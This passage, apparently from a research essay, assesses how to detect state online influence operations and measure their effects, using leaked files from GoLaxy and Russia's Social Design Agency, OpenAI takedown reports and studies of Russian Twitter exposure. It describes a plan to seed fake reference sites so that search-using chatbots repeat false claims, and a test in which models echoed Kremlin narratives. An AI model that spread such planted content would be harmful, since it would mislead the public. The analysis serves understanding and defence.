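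Truncation gets worse when the number of operations is growing, because a larger share of all cases is recent, and the recent cases known so far are only those that were exposed quickly. If AI has made operations more common, the uncorrected average understates the delay by more now than it did before chatbots.

### Counting unseen operations from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between detectors, so it can count some operations that would never have surfaced on their own. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of them turn up in a second catch.

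If company A finds n_A operations, company B finds n_B, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n_A × n_B / m

Suppose there are 100 operations. Company A finds 40, company B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 40, or 30 per cent. If B also found 30 per cent of the operations that A missed, its 30 finds are 30 per cent of the total, which must therefore be 100. The companies found 58 between them, so 42 are still hidden.

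*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which used the method on two French medical databases, lists the method's conditions. Both sources must define a case the same way and cover the same place and period. The population must be closed, meaning that nothing joins or leaves it. Analysts must correctly match the cases that appear in both sources. Every case must be equally likely to be caught, and the sources must be independent.

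Influence operations fit most of these conditions poorly. One company may count a network of accounts as a single operation while another splits it by target country. Some operations are clumsy enough for everyone to find, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The estimate also omits any operation that neither company could ever see.

Shared tips break the independence condition. Suppose A tells B about half of the 40 operations it found, chosen at random. B would have found 6 of those 20 anyway, so it gains 14. B's list grows from 30 to 44 and the overlap from 12 to 26. The formula now gives 40 × 44 / 26, or about 68 operations. The companies have still seen only 58, but the estimated number of hidden operations has dropped from 42 to 10. If A shared everything, the two companies would appear to have found every operation.

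Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, express this as a formula. If p is B's chance of finding an operation by itself and q is the share of A's cases that A passes on, B's chance of listing one of A's cases rises from p to

p + q(1 − p)

Here that is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 65 per cent. Jones and colleagues compare a referral to setting aside some fish from one net and counting them again in the next.

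The companies could correct the estimate if they recorded which cases arrived as tips. B found 6 of the 20 operations that A did not share, which is again 30 per cent. B also found 18 that A had missed. If those 18 are 30 per cent of all the operations A missed, then A missed 60. Adding the 40 that A found brings the total back to 100.

Without such records, adding more sources and more elaborate models may not help. Jones and colleagues studied drug users in England who appeared in treatment, arrest or probation records, three sources linked by referrals. Four models fitted the data on the 192,551 recorded people perfectly, yet their estimates of the total number of drug users ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model selected the one with the highest estimate, which experts considered impossible.

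Public databases of influence operations are even less independent of one another than the companies are. Fulde Hardy (2024), in a paper for Columbia University, describes several, including Disinfodex, which consisted of disclosures by major platforms and the investigators' reports that accompanied them. If two databases copy the same Facebook announcement, their entries reflect a single detection.

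### The Princeton dataset

The Online Political Influence Efforts dataset, run from Princeton University, is one of the longest-running lists of this kind. It covers campaigns by states, or by ruling parties in autocracies, that produce content designed to look as if it came from the target country. It excludes campaigns for private clients unless a state is behind them.

*Trends in Online Influence Efforts* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2020) lists 96 cases and describes that total as a lower bound. Each case is a combination of attacker, target and political goal, so one organisation can account for many cases. For that edition, the team went through 923 news stories as well as research reports. The three authors reviewed 104 new candidates and accepted 23 foreign and 20 domestic efforts, each with at least three sources.

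The dataset records the month and year in which each effort started and ended, but not when an outsider first noticed it or when anyone first reported it publicly, so nobody can calculate those delays from it directly. Its average of 2.7 years for foreign efforts is how long they ran, rather than how long they stayed hidden. But each entry links to its sources, so a researcher could subtract the start date from the date of the earliest source to get the combined detection and disclosure delay. Separating the two would require the platforms' own records.

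The table shows the effect of truncation by comparing the foreign efforts in *Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts* (Martin and Shapiro, 2019) with those in the edition published 13 months later.

| Start year | July 2019 edition | August 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1 | 4 |
| 2014 | 9 | 9 |
| 2015 | 10 | 13 |
| 2016 | 15 | 16 |
| 2017 | 12 | 18 |
| 2018 | 6 | 13 |
| 2019 | – | 3 |
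| Total | 53 | 76 |

In the 2019 edition, new efforts seemed to peak in 2016 and then fall by more than half. In the edition a year later, the peak had moved to 2017, and the figure for 2018 had more than doubled. Of the 23 efforts added, 20 had begun before 2019. For 12 of those, the researchers relied on information released after late June 2019, much of it from Facebook's account removals. The other eight included some that the researchers had missed or had rejected for lack of evidence, so not all of the growth was due to late exposure.

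Three of the additions were Egyptian, Saudi and Emirati campaigns to influence Libyan politics. They began in 2013, but the researchers could identify them with confidence only after Facebook removed a set of accounts in August 2019, about six years later.

The table allows a rough nowcast for 2019. If that year's count of 3 efforts grew in the same proportion as 2018's, which rose from 6 to 13, it would reach 6 or 7 after another year. If it then grew in the same proportion as 2017's, which rose from 12 to 18, it would reach about 10. This estimate needs caution because the counts are tiny and the next update added few efforts. *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2023) lists only 78 foreign efforts up to early 2021, two more than the previous count. By September 2024 the total was 107, according to Princeton SPIA's *Just How Influential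 Are Foreign Governments' Social Influence Campaigns?* (2024).

### Is the recent decline real?

Jacob Shapiro, the Princeton political scientist who helped create the dataset, has changed his view of the trend. In September 2020 he co-wrote an article called *Political Influence Through Social Media Is Growing, But Slowly*. In October 2025 he told a seminar that influence efforts had peaked in 2018 and that by 2023 only China and Russia were starting new ones. He said most states had stopped using them abroad, though many still used them at home. According to CREST's summary of the talk, *Disinformation* (2025), he also saw little direct evidence of effects, although almost nobody had studied operations in conflict zones.

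The peak is more believable than the low figure for 2023. Operations from 2019 and 2020 had at least four years to surface before the talk, so if their numbers were still low, truncation probably explains only part of the fall. Operations from 2023 had less than three years, and in the illustration half of the operations that young would still be hidden.

The countries that seem to have stopped may also be harder to observe. Martin and colleagues noted in 2020 that states were increasingly hiring marketing firms and local people, which sometimes made it impossible to say which government was responsible. When Facebook removed accounts run by Archimedes Group, an Israeli marketing firm, researchers could not identify its clients. Greene found that experts could reliably attribute operations in only a few countries, mostly Western. An operation with no known sponsor may be missing from a count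 of states that start campaigns.

### Whether effective operations are harder to find

Known operations may also be more or less effective than hidden ones, and people disagree about which. FDD's *America Resilient in the Face of Aggressive Foreign Malign Influence* (2024), a think-tank memo on that year's US elections, concedes that some operations may have been too sophisticated for researchers to detect. It also argues that researchers exposed many operations before they reached a large audience, and that the US government quickly exposed content that did.

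The evidence comes from operations that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many popular ones went unattributed. A post that millions of people see does have more potential witnesses, and journalists and platforms have more reason to investigate it, but people can see a post without learning who paid for it.

The opposing argument is that the same skills make an operation both persuasive and hard to detect. A persona that convinces local people may convince an investigator too. Greene adds that an operation can have little reach overall and still draw strong engagement from a particular group.

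Both arguments can be right, because the first is mostly about reach and the second about effect. A noisy campaign that persuades nobody may be easier to catch than a quiet one that persuades a few hundred officials. I expect known cases to include too many of the noisy kind, but the size of that bias depends on how often investigators find each kind. Suppose 20 of 100 operations are effective and investigators find half of the ineffective ones. If they find a quarter of the effective ones, 11 per cent of known cases will be effective, compared with the true figure of 20 per cent. If they find three quarters, the figure will be 27 per cent. Investigators can't tell from the list of known cases which situation applies.

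When Shapiro began a new project on these effects in 2024, he expected that most online efforts achieve little but that there had been "some notable successes". To test this, researchers would need cases that came to light for reasons unrelated to their audience, such as a leak of one contractor's complete list of projects. If outsiders had already exposed 8 of 20 projects on such a list, researchers would know that contractor's detection rate and could check whether the 12 missed projects had done better than the 8.

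## What operators' own documents show

Leaks, hacks and prosecutors have made public the internal files of several operators since 2024, and other operators have exposed theirs by editing them with a chatbot. The files contain information that outside investigators can rarely find, such as who ordered the work, whom it targeted and what the staff thought was going wrong. But many are sales pitches and progress reports written to please a client or a boss, so even authentic files can be misleading.

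Whether someone planned a system, whether anyone used it, and whether it worked are separate questions. A proposal is good evidence of a plan. Evidence that anyone carried it out usually has to come from traces outside the organisation, such as accounts or websites. Operators almost never make the comparison that would show whether the system worked.

### GoLaxy's 399 pages

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein a link to a set of PDFs in Mandarin. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he took them for spam at first, then pasted passages into a language model to find out what they were. They came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with nearly 1,000 staff that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein passed them to Brett Benson, who speaks Mandarin and was initially very sceptical. The two revealed the files in August 2025, and Vanderbilt has since released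 them as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

The employee who apparently leaked the files was upset about pay and working conditions. Most of the pages are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025).

Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, later worked through the whole set. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises its analysis. GoLaxy's main product is the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, which the company presented as four steps:

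1. Monitoring. The system collects posts and articles, tracks which stories are gaining attention and records the political stance of media outlets and prominent accounts. The claimed intake included 1.8 million WeChat articles a day.
2. Choosing targets. Around the time of Hong Kong's 2020 national security law, GoLaxy said, it filtered 180,000 Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors and just over 100 opinion leaders.
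3. Writing. AI tools draft text, rewrite it in several styles and fit it to a particular audience.
4. Distribution. Hundreds of fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and elsewhere post, comment and repost under the control of one dashboard.

To keep platforms from linking the accounts, GoLaxy planned to give each persona its own device, with foreign phone numbers and proxy internet addresses.

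The data collection looks real and large. The Taiwan database held 170 detailed profiles of politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island. The files also included a weekly report on Taiwanese opinion that covered 634,448 online items from late November 2023, weeks before the presidential election.

There is less evidence that GoLaxy used the rest of the system. The company described pushing messages in Hong Kong that played down opposition to the security law, and using fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies. In December 2023 it recommended messages for Taiwan that would exploit divisions among voters, but The New York Times could not tell whether GoPro ever generated or posted any of them automatically. Another Taiwan project, for at least 100 personas that could chat in Mandarin, Hoklo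 and English, appears only as a plan.

Doublethink Lab looked for the fake accounts and identified four with confidence, two of them because GoLaxy engineers, whose names and photographs appear in the files, had followed or befriended them. Four is far fewer than hundreds, though researchers can't find accounts that GoLaxy hid well or that platforms had already deleted. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a German Marshall Fund study of China's opinion-management industry, adds that the known accounts were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy also had trouble creating Facebook personas and was short of money.

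Goldstein and Benson read the same files as evidence that AI-driven propaganda was already "operational, sophisticated". Ohlberg's reading fits the outside evidence better for the years the files cover, but it may not hold for 2026. GoLaxy has since adopted models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and files from 2023 can't show how it uses those models.

GoLaxy boasted that GoPro had "already produced certain political effects" but gave no measurements. The pandemic campaign evidently failed, since public opposition eventually forced Beijing to drop the policy.

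Published accounts of GoLaxy's profiles of American politicians conflict. The New York Times counted 117 current and former members of Congress in the files, all of them Republicans. The Online Citizen describes data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and included Democrats. The repeated number suggests that somebody mistook the name of a Congress for a head count, or the reverse. A profile shows only interest in a person, and former US officials said they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States.

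GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and said its products relied mainly on open data. The material it removed from its website included a blog post about pitching its AI tools to senior Chinese police and security officials, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push*. The deletions support the files' account of who the clients were, but they aren't evidence of what the system could do.

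### The Social Design Agency's encyclopedias

The Social Design Agency is a Moscow firm that works for the Kremlin on what it calls "information warfare". In 2024, the US Justice Department and European media published some of its internal papers, including meeting minutes taken by its founder, Ilya Gambashidze. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, a Bloomberg article by Baker and Bengani (2026), describes a second leak of 73 files dated from May 2023 to April 2026. The Armenian outlet Fact Investigation Platform had reported on some of the files earlier.

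The newer files describe "Project 2026", a plan for reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that search engines and chatbots would treat as sources. For Armenia, the agency proposed to copy Wikipedia, track which pages drew the most readers and add its own material to them, including invented crimes by a leading politician. For Germany, a planning paper from January 2026 reported that 200,000 pages already existed. It set a target of editing 100 articles each month and using them to "train" six AI platforms. At that rate, staff would edit 0.6 per cent of the pages in a year, so most of the site presumably served to make the doctored articles look respectable.

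"Train" may be a loose word here, because a chatbot that searches the web before answering can use a planted page without being retrained. It is most likely to do so when no better page exists. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of its 128 answers. The test did not single out the agency's own sites. The result makes the plan look feasible, but because the test deliberately targeted gaps in coverage, it is weak evidence of how the models answer ordinary questions.

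The agency got beyond planning. Most of the 73 files lack its logo, and European officials and researchers judged them genuine partly because they resembled the 2024 papers. The resemblance is weak evidence on its own, since a forger could have copied the published style. Baker and Bengani also checked screenshots of the operation's publishing system against old records of internet addresses. All 42 websites in the screenshots had existed, almost all of them at a single Russian internet address that also appears in the files, which a forger would have found very hard to arrange.

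The reporters also found three Armenian copies of Wikipedia that were registered in January 2026. Their hosting company has since suspended them. The agency's Armenian proposal is dated 14 April, so either someone had started early or the agency was pitching work already under way.

There is no sign that the Armenian sites changed the election. The proposal's goal was 5,000 visitors a day within three months, which, counted from April, would end after the vote on 7 June. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, a target of false Russian stories, won decisively. As with the Taiwanese result in 2024, his victory can't show how many votes he lost because of the stories.

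The chats in the leak reveal more about the chain of command. In them, a Kremlin official, Sofia Zakharova, discusses funding and approvals under the name "Kristin Kiler". In July 2024 she told colleagues that they were still waiting for a go-ahead from "SVK", most likely Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's deputy chief of staff. Outside investigators can spend years on attribution without finding evidence this direct.

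### A Russian tool that never arrived

*Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes a plan by Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) for an AI assistant called PAUK, the Russian word for spider. PAUK was a monitoring tool rather than an influence operation, but it is a useful warning about how to read the other files. A crawler would gather reports from news sites and Telegram channels, officers would rate and sort them for daily briefings, and a chatbot would search the results together with material from closed sources. Its answers could include a person's date of birth, phone number and number plate. The system would start with 30 users and might grow to 400.

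Micord, a small company in Kazan, received real FSB briefings from January 2024 to June 2025 to train and test the system. More than 550 of the items in them came from independent Russian media. Micord stopped work in the autumn of 2025 without having delivered anything functional.

Hackers broke into Micord that December and stole files including its designs and task tracker. Someone with only the designs could easily have reported that the FSB had an AI system linking news coverage to personal records. GoLaxy's files contain a lot of design and pitch material, but nobody has published an equivalent record of which jobs its engineers finished.

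### Progress reports edited with ChatGPT

Some operators have unintentionally disclosed internal documents to an AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had the chatbot polish status reports on "cyber special operations". The user described 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams in others, and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics of the Communist Party.

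In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The plan included emailing complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents and stirring up anger over American tariffs to distract from China. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user came back with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead despite the refusal.

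OpenAI's investigators could search the web for hashtags and tactics that a user had named. OpenAI did the same with the internal reports of Dark Clark, its name for the Russian operation behind the Social Research Center. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers the case, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives details.

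| Target | What the operators claimed | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Sanae Takaichi | They launched hashtags and asked Japanese influencers for support | A few posts, mostly with no engagement; at most 4 views on YouTube and 108 on Pixiv, an art site |
| Jie Lijian, a Chinese dissident | They spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos | Voice of America had reported such posts spreading in August 2023 |
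| Hui Bo, another dissident | Thousands of abusive reports got his X account restricted | X had restricted the account, but OpenAI could not confirm the reports |
| Schools in Lima | A fake official email told them to hold events honouring Ukraine and mentioning the nationalist Stepan Bandera | Matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a Polish politician's reaction |

The Chinese user reported that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3 per cent, got more than 300 shares or comments. This is the user's most believable figure, because an official who wanted to impress a superior would be unlikely to invent such a poor result.

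View counts are a poor guide to the harassment, however, because a threat against a dissident can work even if only the dissident reads it, whereas a smear against a prime minister fails if only four people watch it. The user reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI could not verify this but thought it deserved serious attention, given the physical and psychological pressure the user described. Three of the accounts the user had named as targets, including Hui Bo's, were still active at the end of November 2025.

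The Dark Clark operators were less candid than the Chinese user. They took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not take their claims of impact at face value. Still, Antoniuk notes that a few of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, and OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 on the six-category Breakout Scale, its highest rating so far. The press coverage in Peru and Poland shows that the operation reached an audience, but it is unknown whether the coverage lowered anyone's opinion of Ukraine.

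The same October report covers an Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, whose results were easier to check. It placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, and anyone can look the articles up. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't measure how many people read the planted articles. The operation's batches of social media comments got very little response. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a hired firm, and such a firm can also show its client the published articles.

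### Why contractors overstate their results

Vendors in this market gain by exaggerating. Ohlberg traces the growth of the Chinese industry partly to a 2016 directive that required government units at every level to respond promptly to public criticism. Hospitals, courts, universities and tax bureaus all became customers, and many vendors now compete for them with similar products. A firm that promises less than its rivals is likely to lose the contract, and a tax bureau has little way to tell whose fake accounts persuade people.

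Some pitches may never lead to any work. A ChatGPT user connected to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, edited a proposal for an election-interference team, apparently in Africa. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the pitches.

Progress reports can also overstate an operation's effect while honestly listing only real events. Suppose an operator tries to stir up protests in a region where eight would have happened in a given month anyway, and causes two more. All ten suit the client, and the operator may not know which two it caused. A report that lists all ten overstates the effect fivefold. The client can't correct for this because, like outside researchers, it doesn't know how many protests would have happened without the operation.

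Operators' admissions of failure are more credible than their boasts, but they can also be self-serving. GoLaxy's complaints about Facebook and funding appear in files that include a pitch to senior figures at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a company asking for money has reason to describe problems that money would solve.

### What the files reveal early

Operators' documents can show a client, a target list or a method long before anyone can measure an effect, and sometimes before the operation starts. How early depends on how the documents get out.

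| Files | Work described | Reached outsiders | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy | Mostly 2020 to 2023 | April 2025 | August 2025 |
| Micord (PAUK) | Until autumn 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Social Design Agency, second leak | May 2023 to April 2026 | Not known | By June 2026 |
| Chinese status reports | Campaigns from 2023 to late 2025 | By late November 2025 | February 2026 |

The public learned of GoLaxy's claimed work in Hong Kong about five years after the event, and of its recommendations on Taiwan about 20 months after. American spy agencies had been watching the company and may have detected this work before the leak, which gave the public its first chance to examine the evidence.

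OpenAI was far quicker. The user typed in the Takaichi plan before the campaign began, and investigators were recording view counts by 28 November, about a month after it launched. This speed is possible only when operators choose a chatbot whose maker monitors its use. The same Chinese user mentioned colleagues running DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, where no AI company can see the prompts.

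Leaks and hacks can also show who paid for an operation, which is seldom clear from its posts and accounts. In November 2026, a hack exposed the financiers of John Mark Dougan, an American who spreads fabricated stories for Russia, as Bernhard (2026) reported in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* ("Your fight is on the information front").

None of these files contains a credible estimate of the operations' effects, and governments have not produced one either. Defense One reports that US intelligence officials under President Biden never assessed how well foreign campaigns worked, because that would have meant searching through Americans' social media posts.

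The files could still shorten the evaluation delay by helping researchers decide where to look. A dated hashtag or a list of target groups shows who was meant to see the material and when. GoLaxy's weekly reports on Taiwan might also provide part of a baseline, although they track what people posted rather than what they believed. Abandoned projects could provide comparison groups. If a contractor chose five similar towns and ran out of money after two, the other three would make a better comparison than towns it had never considered, unless it had started with the easiest ones.

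## Studies that match records of exposure to attitudes and output

Operators' files can show whom they hoped to reach. To estimate an operation's effect, researchers also need to know who could see the material and what those people thought before and afterwards. Few studies have had both kinds of data. The most detailed ones examine Twitter posts made around the 2016 US presidential election by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian organisation behind PeaceData.

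### How Twitter's archive made the studies possible

The IRA began its English-language work on American politics around 2014 and had more than 80 employees doing it by July 2016, according to Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*.

On 31 October 2017, almost a year after the election, Facebook and Twitter gave a Senate subcommittee figures for the IRA's audience. Facebook said that 126 million of its users could have seen IRA content over two years. Twitter counted 288 million views in two and a half months. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that the two figures aren't comparable, since one counts people and the other counts views. Neither figure identifies individual users.

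To study effects, researchers needed the names of the accounts so they could look for those accounts' posts in the feeds of people whose opinions they already knew. On 17 October 2018, Twitter published an archive of over nine million tweets from about 3,800 Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts, according to *#TrollTracker*, a series by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

A study of the IRA's effect on Twitter users in late 2017 appeared in November 2019, 25 months after the Senate hearing. Eady and colleagues' study of votes in the 2016 election appeared in January 2023, 62 months after the hearing. Waiting for Twitter's archive accounts for less than a year of each delay.

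### Who had Russian posts in their feeds

Eady and colleagues used a YouGov survey of 1,496 American Twitter users. YouGov surveyed them in three waves between April and the end of October 2016, then asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. The respondents had all agreed to share their Twitter names, so the researchers listed every account each person followed and collected the 1.2 billion posts those accounts had made in the eight months before election day. Once Twitter had named the IRA accounts, the researchers could search this collection for IRA posts, including those that ordinary users had retweeted.

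About 63 per cent of the participants had at least one IRA post in their feed. The same share of all American Twitter users would be roughly 32 million people. But 1 per cent of the participants, or about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

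Other political posts far outnumbered the Russian ones. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained 106 posts a day from national news media, 35 from American politicians and about 4 from the IRA, though the median participant had none from the IRA.

The researchers then looked at how each person's views had changed. Participants had given their views on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, on a scale from 0 to 100. They had also stated their general ideology and placed Trump and Clinton on the same scales, which showed how far apart they thought the candidates were. People with more IRA posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart.

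To estimate the effect on votes, the researchers used their model to compare people's actual exposure with no exposure. The result was an estimated fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

### What the null result rules out

IRA posts in people's Twitter feeds are unlikely to have decided Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points, even if their effect was at the top of that interval, 0.78 points. The estimate applies only to Twitter users, who made up about 21 per cent of American adults. Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes. So if Wisconsin resembled the rest of the country, a rise of 0.78 points among Twitter users would have changed the margin there by about 0.78 × 2 × 0.21, or 0.33 points, which is less than half of what Clinton needed.

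The result for attitudes does not rule out small effects. Eady and colleagues tested whether they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary), and they could for 17 of the 18 outcomes. But they cite a large field experiment in which targeted adverts on political issues had effects of about 0.01 standard deviations. The test could therefore have missed the effects of an IRA campaign several times as persuasive as those adverts.

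The study is also observational. Looking at changes within each person removes fixed differences, such as Republicans' greater support for Trump from the start, but not differences in how people's views were already changing. For example, if people with IRA posts in their feeds would otherwise have become less supportive of Trump, the posts could have prevented that change, and the study would have found no relationship. Eady and colleagues say it is a strong assumption that nothing like this happened, and they don't claim to have measured a causal effect with confidence.

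### An earlier study with 44 exposed people

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, the November 2019 study by Bail, Guay and colleagues, reused a survey they had designed for an experiment on whether following accounts from the other political side changes people's politics. YouGov interviewed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, first in October 2017 and again in November. Twitter gave the researchers the numerical IDs of 4,256 IRA accounts, most of which were missing from its public archive.

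The researchers examined six outcomes. Two were about hostility to the other party, including whether participants would be unhappy if a relative married one of its supporters. Two were about ideology. The last two came from Twitter and were the number of political accounts participants followed and how many of those accounts leaned towards their own party.

About 19 per cent of the participants had interacted with an IRA account at some point, for instance by liking a post, following the account or following someone who mentioned it. But only 44 first did so between the two surveys. Bail and colleagues compared them with 1,106 people who had not, and found no significant effect on any of the six outcomes.

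With so few exposed people, the researchers could have detected only a large effect. A simple comparison of 44 people with 1,106 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations, although a model that adjusts for other characteristics, like the one used here, can detect somewhat smaller differences. To address this, the researchers ran a second test on ideology alone, using YouGov's older records to cover February 2016 to April 2018. That gave them 213 exposed people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations. They again found no effect, even among people who had interacted with IRA accounts three or more times.

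The survey also began late, as the IRA's main campaign was winding down. Twitter's suspensions in early 2017 had already cut the number of IRA accounts active each day from about 300 to 100, and DFRLab dates the end of the main campaign to October 2017.

Bail and colleagues also could not count people who saw an IRA post because someone they followed retweeted it, since Twitter had deleted those retweets along with the originals. Their check suggested that this gap was unlikely to matter. But Eady and colleagues, who had saved the feeds during the campaign, later found that retweets accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of exposures by election day. Some of the 1,106 people in Bail's comparison group had therefore probably seen IRA posts, which would make any effect look smaller than it was.

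The two studies do agree that the people most exposed to the IRA already had firm political views. Bail and colleagues found that contact with IRA accounts made up only about 0.1 per cent of the exposed participants' likes, mentions and retweets.

### Indirect effects

Neither study shows which posts people saw. Someone may follow an account and never scroll far enough to read a particular retweet. This matters a great deal for judging how persuasive the posts were, but less for how many votes they moved, because the average already includes people who scrolled past.

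A more serious gap is that both studies cover only Twitter. They leave out the IRA's work on Facebook and Instagram, as well as the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Clinton's campaign.

Posts can also affect people who never have them in their feeds. Almond and colleagues note that Eric Trump, Donald Trump Jr. and Kellyanne Conway all shared material from @TEN_GOP, a likely IRA account, before the election. Anyone who heard the same claim only on television would count as unexposed. Suppose a false story shifted everyone's attitudes by one point through the news, and shifted those of people with IRA posts in their feeds by a further 0.2 points. Comparing people with and without the posts in their feeds would find only the 0.2. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, a belief that would also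 have reached both groups.

Averages can also hide an effect on a small group. Santos Okholm (2025) argues that Russian propaganda outlets have traditionally aimed at fringe communities in the West rather than at the general public. Eady and colleagues' sample included only about 15 heavily exposed people, too few to examine such a group separately.

Almond and colleagues tried to capture indirect effects by looking at Russian public holidays. IRA staff posted about 35 per cent less on days such as Victory Day on 9 May, which most American voters have no reason to notice. If the posts were helping Trump by any route, his prospects should have dipped on those days. On PredictIt, a betting site that accepted only US citizens, the Republicans' implied chance of winning was about 0.9 percentage points lower on 15 Russian holidays between November 2014 and November 2016 than on the days around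 them. The Democrats' chance was higher by about the same amount. A second betting market showed a similar pattern.

This is the best evidence that the null results may have missed an effect, but it is hard to infer an effect on votes from it. Betting prices reflect what gamblers expect to happen, and a quieter day on Twitter may have changed their expectations without changing how anyone meant to vote. It would be odd if voters' support for Trump fell for a single day and then recovered. With only fifteen holidays, American news on a few of them could also have produced the pattern by chance. The researchers found no matching change in the mood of English-language tweets, in share prices or in early betting on the 2020 election.

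### Why vote totals cannot settle the question

Suppose an operation reaches 5 per cent of voters and moves 2 per cent of those. Support across the whole electorate then shifts by 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 percentage points. If support is near 50 per cent, the number of people needed in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is about

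n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

For a difference of 0.1 points, δ is 0.001 and n is about 3.9 million, almost ten times the electorate in the port case.

An election counts millions of people but provides no comparison group, because nobody can hold it again without the operation. Comparing regions that the operation targeted with regions that it ignored would work only if both would otherwise have shifted by the same amount, to within a tenth of a percentage point. Swings between elections usually vary far more than that from place to place.

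Records of individual exposure make the effect much easier to detect. Among the people the operation reached, the shift is 2 points rather than 0.1, and detecting a difference 20 times as large takes a sample 1/400 the size. Earlier interviews with the same people help further, because most voters keep their views. If answers before and after the operation are correlated at 0.9, adjusting for the earlier answer removes about 80 per cent of the variation that obscures the effect.

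| Comparison | Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Whole electorate with and without the operation | 0.1 points | 3.9 million |
| Exposed and unexposed people, interviewed once | 2 points | 9,800 |
| Exposed and unexposed people, interviewed before and after | 2 points | 1,900 |

The smaller samples make a study affordable, but they don't make the two groups alike.

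### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

Researchers can also match an operation's output to the date it started using AI. This shows what AI added (the uplift) and doesn't require data about the audience.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet and listed invented journalists. The site mixed ordinary news with false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. A false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress.

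Until September 2023, the site copied its articles almost word for word, mainly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. On 20 September, the wording became original, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere. One article from that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included leftover instructions to favour Republicans or take a cynical tone about NATO. Some showed that the operators had used AI to score news stories before choosing which to rewrite.

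The researchers downloaded the site's complete record before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November. The site had published less in the two months before the switch, so comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times that of the busier period before the slowdown.

The site also began to draw on a wider range of sources, including Fox News and Russian-language state media. The researchers measured the breadth of its topics with a quantity called entropy,

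H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and one that mixes many topics scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Since this is an average over articles, it mainly shows that each article covered more topics, and the new sources are better evidence that the site as a whole had broadened.

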